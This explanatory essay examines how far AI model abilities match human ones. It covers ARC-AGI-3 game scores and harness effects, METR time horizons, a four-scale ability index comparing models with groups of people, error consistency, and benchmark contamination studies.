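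A score of 25% could come from an AI that completed every level but took twice as many actions as people. But scores below 1% are very poor, because even an AI that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people, would score 6.7%.

The score counts only actions in the game. The AI can reason for any length of time between actions, so the score measures how much experience it needs, not how much computation. In September, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the test's 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

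### From below 1% to 100%

No leading model scored above 0.5% when the test came out in March. ARC Prize's *Results* list scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and 99.95% for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

These scores come from two kinds of harness. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its replies. The "provider adapter" uses each company's features for preserving a model's hidden reasoning and summarising long conversations.

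| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Many smaller models still score very low on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in November but 2.6% on the games, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8%. The games may be a harder test of the same ability, since every model that scores above 90% on them also scores above 90% on the puzzles. The gap could also mean that solving static puzzles and exploring a game are separate skills.

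### How the spring models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that scored below 0.5% on the benchmark. The most common problem was that a model identified an action's effect but not its purpose. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the container and then dip it to copy the pattern in the corner.

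The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook a key-matching game for Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea. This looks like the same weakness Karpathy had complained about in coding agents, which mistook an unusual program for the usual kind.

Finally, a model could complete a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 actions even though it misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

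The two models failed differently. Opus settled quickly on a theory and stuck to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often thought of the right idea but never committed to it. (GPT-5.5 didn't reveal its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize studied it in a separate mode that asked for more explanation.)

### How Astra solved the games

Four months later, GPT-6 Astra could do what the spring models couldn't. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of symbols and rules, using a shorthand it invented. One note recorded the level, the position of a rotating hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and another listed the order in which to extend and retract them. The spring models also took notes, but Astra's were much more precise.

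ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a path, then added one for combat and one to handle moving patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. People don't play like this, and the human testers had no computer or notepad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

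With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median for players who completed the level. In August 2025, after a preview contest, ARC Prize wrote that action efficiency revealed a clear divide between people and AI. It had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need far more exploration than people. Instead, leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people.

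ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games are more orderly than real work, since they all share one narrow format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. Faisal reports that the next test, planned for early 2027, will require models to come up with new ideas.

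Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robust its symbolic models are. He expects many problems in open-ended work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, provides some support for this. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including two that had scored 97.7% and 100% on the games, met the standard it expects of an employee.

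### Whether memory is part of the system

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points to the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. The dispute began in July, when OpenAI complained about how the standard harness treated GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's models reason privately before they act. The standard harness deleted that reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from the record of moves and its own brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid takes 4,096 characters at one character per cell, so at most 42 grids fit within that limit, while some levels take people about 50 actions.

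OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, which OpenAI calls compaction, replaces old messages with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

Chollet accepted most of this. The Decoder quotes him as saying that general-purpose settings are fair if the developer didn't create them for ARC-AGI-3, every customer can use them, and testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

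The provider adapter seems the fairer comparison with people, who could remember their earlier moves. The standard harness leaves a model with only its notes after each move, but it is still a useful test of whether the model can tell what it will need to remember and write it down. Claude Fable 5.2 does better than GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness and slightly worse with the adapter.

Constantin's headline overstates the harness's contribution, because the model improved greatly with either harness. In the standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. With retained reasoning and compaction, it rose from 38.3% on the easier public games to 99.9% on the harder hidden ones.

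Some harnesses give models much more help than memory alone. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 85.1% with software that makes the model write a prediction for each batch of moves and check it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and use it to plan. The team reached 99% by running Claude Opus 4.8 first, trying again with Claude Fable 5 on any game that scored below 80, and keeping the better result.

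Neither group changed the model's weights, so the models must already have had most of the necessary abilities. But people designed the method the models used, and could look at the public games while doing so. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on public games as evidence of progress, and points out that a program can score 100% on them just by replaying human moves.

In an early experiment, researchers built harnesses after seeing only three games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examines a less obvious kind of help. Its specialised agent sorts observations by level and attempt and follows a set policy for restarting, which can give it an advantage over a general agent with the same information.

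It is reasonable to count software as part of the system if its designers would use it unchanged for unrelated work. Software that retains a model's reasoning counts, since OpenAI uses it for chat and coding, but a policy for restarting ARC levels doesn't, because the insight behind it came from the designer.

### Practice on similar games

The developers may also have trained their models on similar games. They had a strong motive, since the test is famous and such games are checkable and, in Patel's word, "grindable". ARC-AGI-3's designers expected that someone might generate many lookalikes. Such training might explain the rise from 7.8% to nearly 100% in eight weeks, but a better general model could explain it too.

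The hidden games make simple memorisation very unlikely. A model that had practised on thousands of invented games would still have to discover new rules in each hidden one. OpenAI also mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This win is weaker evidence than it sounds because the game is a sequel, and people have written a great deal about the original.

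If developers did train on lookalikes, Astra's score would count for less under Chollet's formula, because the hidden games would be closer to what it had practised, but the score would still have some value. Practice at working out unknown rules might help a model operate an unfamiliar program or laboratory instrument, or it might help only with games on coloured grids. The ARC scores don't show which is true.

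### What specialised entrants show

ARC Prize's contests make specialisation easier to study because prize-winners have to publish their systems. Entrants to the ARC-AGI-3 contest get nine hours on limited hardware without internet access, so they can't use the leading companies' models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. The approach matters a great deal, since *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53% for another entrant under the same limits.

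*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the leaderboard during the contest. It uses an open Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on one graphics card. The agent tests its ideas about a game's rules a few moves at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. Frieder didn't train any weights on the test games or add a trained strategy for exploring them. However, one of the final entries switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning on the system's own earlier runs.

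Frieder credits the result to many separate choices rather than any single component. The system shows that a model need not be among the largest to learn unfamiliar games from a modest number of moves. But some of the credit for its efficient learning belongs to its designer, who chose how it would explore, what it would record and when it would change weights, all with this contest in mind.

Specialised systems do better on the older puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 24%. The winner was a small language model that NVIDIA's team had trained on 3.26 million puzzle samples, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

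Systems with no general knowledge can solve some of these puzzles. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each.

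GPT-4o would presumably have done worse than either on these puzzles, since it scored only 5% on the easier first set, but it is no less general than a program for solving grid puzzles. A system can therefore score well on ARC-AGI-2 and still be as narrow as AlphaGo. A good score is stronger evidence of generality in a model that can also write programs and translate contracts, because the same network has to do everything.

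### Learning that lasts

Astra's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it starts the next session without anything it worked out about the game. ARC Prize calls carrying lessons from one level to the next "continual learning", which overstates it. The median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes.

A person who plays nine games in an afternoon still remembers them the next day and is probably a little better at the tenth. An employee builds on experience in the same way over months.

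Notes can make up for part of this. Frieder's agents keep files when a game becomes too long for the model to take in at once, and an agent could also keep its files for the next task. Faisal reports that in the winning paper of the 2026 contest, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, the model can use code to search a complete record of what it saw and did. An agent with such a record could remember a client's preferences for years, more reliably than most people do.

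Files work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. For example, a written rule might not capture what Patel's biologist looks for in a slide. An agent could store the pictures and look at them again each time, but it also has to identify when an old note applies, which gets harder as the files grow.

The alternative is to change the weights, as some ARC-AGI-2 entrants already do. They briefly train the network on the few examples in each puzzle before answering, a method called test-time training. But NVIDIA's 2025 system learned a separate set of small adjustments for each puzzle, so this training didn't steadily improve it from one puzzle to the next. Keeping every change is risky because training on new material can damage old skills, as Huan and colleagues found.

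A system that doesn't retain what it learns between sessions could still be as general as a person across tasks that fit into one session, and sessions are getting longer. It would fall short in jobs where people learn most of the skill through months of practice and nobody has written it down.

### The data that training needs

Sutskever's claim that models generalise much worse than people is compatible with a model learning a game in fewer moves than a person, because he was thinking mainly of training. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. One version of the open model OLMo3 that Wen and colleagues studied had been trained on 4.9 trillion tokens and was still only partway through pretraining. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, but that is still tens of thousands of times as much language.

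The comparison is unfair to the model in some ways. Children also learn from sight, touch and other people's reactions, and they start with brains shaped by evolution. The model learns far more subjects than any child does. But there is a similar gap on the ARC puzzles, which involve neither language nor a wide range of subjects. NVIDIA's network needed millions of samples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, while the human testers had no training and each puzzle was solved by at least some of them.

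Astra is therefore a more efficient learner than the typical person if one counts from the first move of a new game, but probably a far less efficient one if one counts from the start of pretraining. Chollet's formula counts only knowledge relevant to the task, and the designers tried to make most of a model's training data irrelevant. They can't have succeeded completely, since a model trained on the code of thousands of puzzle games has learned a lot about how people design them. In the spring, though, that knowledge mostly misled models.

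The same question arises in a milder form for people, since nobody counts evolution or twelve years of school as part of the experience an adult needs to learn a card game. For practical purposes, it is reasonable to count a model's experience from the first move, because the same pretraining serves every later task. The inefficiency of training matters again when a task is too long to learn in one session or too hard to describe in notes. A developer then has to train the model on the task, which may take thousands of examples. A person wouldn't need that many, and they may not exist.

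## How far model abilities differ from human ones, and whether the gaps are closing

GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person, yet even the best models have done worse than an ordinary employee at some office work. Individual contrasts like this don't show how much the abilities of models and people differ overall. To measure that, researchers have to give both the same tests, then repeat the comparison as new models come out to see whether the gaps are closing.

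### People and models on four scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number. In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published an extended version that also covers people. Most people do almost perfectly on some visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single number doesn't work for people because it can't place them above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

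The lab therefore gave each test-taker four abilities, using a method from educational testing:

1. Collect benchmark scores for AI models and for nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.
2. Give each benchmark a difficulty and four weights, which set how much each ability counts towards the score.
3. Multiply each of a test-taker's abilities by the benchmark's weight for it, add the results and subtract the difficulty. Call the total S.
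4. Turn S into an expected score, where g is the score from pure guessing: expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−S)).
5. Have a computer search for the abilities, weights and difficulties that fit the known scores. Many combinations fit, so the result is a range of plausible values for each ability.

Suppose a puzzle test depends only on puzzle ability, and a science test with four options per question depends only on science knowledge. Each test has a difficulty of 1 and a weight of 1 on its own ability. An invented person and an invented model would then get these scores:

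| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle ability | 2 | 0 |
| Science ability | −1 | 2 |
| Expected score on the puzzles | 73% | 27% |
| Expected score on the science test | 34% | 80% |

The table below shows where the best models stood on the lab's four scales in late August 2026. "Skilled generalists" are capable people working outside their own field, such as a historian with a PhD answering chemistry questions.

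| Scale | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles | Above average adults, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists | Above committees of experts by mid-2027 |
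| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, on old data | None |

When the lab held back some scores and predicted them from the rest, predictions using four scales were far more accurate than those using one. This is good evidence that people and models have different ability profiles, though some of the improvement probably comes from differences among the models.

The exact positions are much less certain. Only 6% of the table of scores is filled in, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the program produced different sets of scales until the lab added two assumptions. The first is that each release in a family of models is probably better than the last. The second is that experts are at least as good as generalists, and generalists at least as good as average adults, at *every* ability. The second assumption is doubtful,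 since a chemist needn't be better than a bus driver at visual puzzles. Yet much of the human profile depends on it, because average adults mostly took the tests that people find easy and experts mostly took the hard ones.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still behind average adults on fluid intelligence but were about to overtake every human group at agentic work.

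Some of the human comparison groups are also very small. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, one computer science PhD student who "does not especially like mathematics" represents the skilled generalists, and one three-time olympiad gold medallist represents the experts. On one visual test, three volunteers represent the average adult. A forecast that models will match experts by a particular spring can't be reliable if the experts' level is this uncertain.

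The science scale needs the most caution. On it, every model since 2023 has beaten every group of people, including committees of experts, although nobody thinks the models of 2023 were better scientists than those experts. The lab suggests that these tests reward breadth of recall. For example, on one set of chemistry questions, people with a PhD in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The model has read about every part of chemistry, including the many parts outside any one chemist's specialty.

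Nobody has run most of the older question-answering tests on a leading model, so people may no longer lead on them. The fluid intelligence result may also be out of date, because the forecasts start from 1 September and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on the ARC-AGI-3 games came a day later.

### Different questions and different mistakes

Two test-takers with the same score can fail on completely different questions. Researchers can measure this by counting how often both are right or both are wrong, then correcting for the agreement they would expect by chance:

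error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4, so chance agreement is 0.68. If they fail on the same 20 questions, their error consistency is 1. If they share no mistakes, they agree on 60 questions and their error consistency is −0.25.

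Different language models often make similar mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. Models may therefore be growing more similar to each other without becoming more human-like.

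Researchers can also compare the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asks skilled professionals to do software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent usually works several times faster.

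The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time were a perfect guide, it would have had about an even chance at every task near its horizon.

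Part of this would also be true of any individual programmer, who would find some two-hour tasks routine and others impossible. So it is better evidence that GPT-5 was specialised than that its specialisms were unlike a human's.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a more systematic difference using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes people, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. It did rise this way over most of the range, but it hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

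METR observed that agents often write a program in one go and need to look up fewer things than people, which may explain why they compare better with people on short tasks than on long ones. If a person spends most of a half-hour task reading documentation and typing, a model can skip most of the work. Longer tasks may depend more on planning and on finding out why something failed, which models can't skip.

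Researchers can also change a question in a way that hardly affects people's answers and check whether a model's answers change. The sum about undersized kiwis and the letter puzzles with scrambled alphabets are examples. Those results show how models once differed from people, but they are a poor guide to models that can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The kiwi sum has also been public for so long that a correct answer to it would prove little.

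### Whether capable systems become alike inside

Similar mistakes can have different causes. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a 2023 post, argues that a system can predict something well without working the way that thing works. A programmer can predict what a short Python program will print without translating it into machine code and running the instructions one at a time. Similarly, a network could predict human writing without thinking like a human. The post suggests that when the network's errors looked human, this was probably because it happened to be about as good at the task as a distracted person.

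Another question in the post is whether a language model that aliens trained on their own internet would work more like the aliens or more like a language model trained on human text.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed a hypothesis that suggests a third answer, that capable systems might all be alike. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. Huh and colleagues think that as networks become more capable, their representations converge, because they are all modelling the same world. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we see is a shadow of a deeper reality.

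"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect neural networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves a network fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the representations that work best. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

To test the idea, Huh and colleagues gave photographs to image models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they measured the share of its nearest neighbours that were the same in both models. If a harbour scene has ten nearest neighbours in each model and four match, its score is 0.4. Language models that were better at language agreed more closely with the image models, even though the two kinds of model had learned from different data. But the highest agreement was only about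 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether that should count as high.

Later tests support part of the hypothesis. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues built a program that learned to translate one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples. This could hardly work if the two models organised language in unrelated ways. But in 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common measures of similarity rise simply because networks get bigger. Once they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though different models still tended to place the same items close together.

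It is also unclear what the models are converging on. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, choosing what to record. Two models trained on this material might converge because both have learned what interests people, rather than the one right way to represent the world. The ideal test would use a model trained on records made by a nonhuman intelligence.

Whether models are becoming more like brains is a separate issue. A commenter on the 2023 post lists more than a dozen papers that compare language models with recordings of brain activity, and argues that together they count against the view that models are very alien. The commenter also mentions unpublished results in which larger models predicted brain activity better. The author replies that the papers mostly concern the parts of the brain that process language, and that similar structure doesn't guarantee similar function.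 Those limits seem fair, but the papers are still some evidence of likeness, and they concern language, which is what these models do best.

If the hypothesis is right, a more general model's internal representations would be more like a person's, because it would have to represent more of the same world that people do. Its mix of strengths and weaknesses could still be unusual. A model might represent "cup" and "saucer" as closely related, as people do, but forget a client's wishes overnight, because its memory depends on how developers built it rather than on how it represents concepts.

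Convergence would also affect how far skills spread. If one representation serves many tasks, improving it for one task could help with others, as in the deep world. But a shared representation is not enough for a skill to spread. For example, two people can have the same understanding of a piano even if only one of them can play it.

### How fast time horizons have grown

Each task in METR's first set took people between one second and 16 hours. The best models' time horizon on these tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which METR (2026) confirmed with a larger set. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

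Critics have mostly attacked the individual numbers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the progress of 2025 took place in the range of one to four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were estimated to take people that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model's success on a few very long tasks was moving the estimate by many hours, and METR warned that its old task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

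The rate of growth is more secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, including those caused by leaving people who tried a task and failed out of METR's averages. Counting those failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If all the human times are too low by the same proportion, correcting them would raise every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. METR may also have assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and could affect the doubling time. This possible bias remains untested.

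### Closing gaps and parallel curves

The horizon on software tasks doesn't apply to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons in several other fields and found similar exponential growth, but at different levels. Computer use was the outlier. An early version of the comparison put its horizon at about a hundredth of those for software, science questions and maths contests. People scored around 73% on a benchmark of simple computer tasks, which took them a median of about two minutes, while the best systems of the time scored a little over 40%.

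Models can improve in two fields without the gap between those fields closing. Suppose a model's horizon is 64 minutes for coding and 2 minutes for computer use, and the coding horizon doubles every six months. If the computer-use horizon also doubles every six months, the two are rising in parallel, but if it doubles every four months, the gap is closing.

| Month | Coding | Computer use (parallel) | Ratio | Computer use (closing) | Ratio |
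|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 min | 2 min | 32 | 2 min | 32 |
| 12 | 256 min | 8 min | 32 | 16 min | 16 |
| 24 | 1,024 min | 32 min | 32 | 128 min | 8 |

The two horizons become equal after five years in the closing case but never in the parallel case, where the difference between them grows from 62 to 992 minutes within two years. Even in the parallel case, the computer-use horizon eventually passes any fixed level. An employer who needs a model to do half-hour tasks on a screen would have one after two years, and might not care that it could handle coding tasks 32 times as long. A model can therefore overtake people in every field while its abilities remain as uneven as before.

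When two fields improve at the same rate, faster progress also reduces how many years the weaker one is behind, even though the ratio between them stays the same. A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings, so the weaker field is nearly four years behind if both double every seven months, but two years behind if both double every 3.6 months.

Percentage scores can make a gap between two abilities seem to shrink when it hasn't. Suppose a model scores 73% in one field and 12% in another, which puts its abilities 3 units apart on the kind of S-shaped curve that the four-scale index uses. If both abilities rise by 4 units, the scores become 99% and 88%. The gap in scores has shrunk from 61 points to 11, but only because the higher score has almost reached its maximum. Researchers need harder tests in both fields to find out whether the underlying difference has changed.

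In METR's 2025 comparison, models seemed to be improving at similar rates across fields, so the gaps between fields were not clearly closing. But the comparison covered only fields with scorable tests, and the more important gap may be between work that a program can check and other work.

### Checkable and hard-to-score work

Kinniment and colleagues report that in METR's autumn 2026 results, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks, where the work can be checked. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

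METR has also begun to test judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models did worse than people at rating the arguments. It also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if a design can pass METR's bar without its staff considering it useful.

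Models are therefore improving at this kind of judgement, but nobody can yet say whether the gap is closing. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon on checkable tasks grows about tenfold in a year. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" over the same year can't be compared with that growth, because the grades and the horizons have no common unit. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

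Other evidence suggests that the gap may have widened recently. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in AI progress and found one on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths. Progress had not clearly accelerated on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without external tools. Epoch AI notes that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this setup, but also that there was too little early data to detect a change reliably. If progress sped up only in fields where answers can be checked, the gap between those fields and others has been growing.

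A single job can contain both kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well coding agents did on research inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Coding is supposed to be the models' best field, so how easily work can be checked can't fully explain the difference. Inference work may require detailed knowledge of one company's hardware and code, context that a benchmark task usually supplies.

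*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from the same data that benchmarks badly overstate what models can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. Naam uses a stricter horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Converting Epoch AI's index into METR's units gives the leading models a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon inside Google (about 9 minutes).

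The 133-fold ratio is misleading because part of it comes from the conversion rather than the difficulty of real work. METR's highest figure in November was about 27 hours for 50% success, and the horizon for 80% success would have to be shorter. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which are still very large.

Some real tasks may also be impossible as assigned, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests could not succeed whatever their length, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A small share of impossible requests can therefore greatly shorten the 80% horizon while hardly affecting the 50% horizon. This would help explain how OpenAI's agents could have an 80% horizon of around 12 minutes and still complete nearly half of the tasks that last two to four hours.

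Naam's evidence about growth avoids this problem if the share of impossible requests stays constant. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. This is consistent with a widening gap, but the record covers only four months at one company, and employees may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

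## Tests that could tell lasting narrowness from broadening

Much of the evidence so far fits both broadening and lasting narrowness. Broadening means that a model's ability spreads to tasks nobody trained it for, while lasting narrowness means that its ability stays within what developers trained, however much that comes to include. Scores on well-known benchmarks should rise in either case, so we need results that we would expect under only one of them.

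### Why higher scores don't settle the matter

Developers keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a model got better at accounting by practising accounting problems or by learning maths.

When models do conspicuously badly on a test, people write about it online and developers have a reason to train on it, so the weakness may disappear whether or not anything else improves. Scores on famous weaknesses will therefore tend to rise under either view, since a score near zero can hardly fall, and critics will usually be able to find another test that models fail.

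Single failures are ambiguous too, because a model may perform badly at something it is competent to do. Millière and Rathkopf cite a grammar experiment by Hu and Frank. Models often did worse when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" was the better sentence than when the researchers checked which one the models gave a higher probability. Answering the question required the extra skill of judging grammar explicitly.

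*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, argues that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability. To keep this point from excusing every failure, testers can decide beforehand what help to allow, such as worked examples, extra time or a calculator, and count failures that persist with that help.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when material from a test gets into a model's training data. Developers try to remove copies of test questions, but a training example can give away the answer without sharing the question's wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such an example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. One question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a program that turns a list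 of lists into a single list. The training data they examined contained a differently written program that did the same thing.

They could check because Olmo 3's developers publish its training data. They searched all the data used after pretraining and 1% of the pretraining data for the passages closest in meaning to each test question, then had a language model judge a selection of the matches. They found semantic duplicates for every MBPP question and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming-contest benchmark. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzle test, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

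To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark. They then tested it on both halves and on a second benchmark meant to be related to the first.

| Benchmark | Score before | Duplicated half, after | Other half, after | Second benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
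| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points even on questions whose duplicates it had not seen. Keeping test questions private therefore offers little protection if they follow the same pattern as public ones.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the improvement reaches the rest of the benchmark but not related benchmarks. The evidence that it doesn't reach related benchmarks is weaker. Olmo scored barely above chance on the benchmark paired with MuSR, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show any improvement. ZebraLogic was paired with science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval, which was paired with MBPP, also tests short programs, and the score on it rose by more than the score on MBPP.

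They also tried a more realistic amount of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question, and added duplicates of half the MuSR questions at that rate when training three small models. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the questions than matched copies trained without the duplicates. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the clean copy got worse.

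A ten-point effect is plausible for a benchmark like MBPP, whose exercises are so basic that people have written many versions of them. Subtracting ten points from every score would be wrong, because the search of Olmo's data found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

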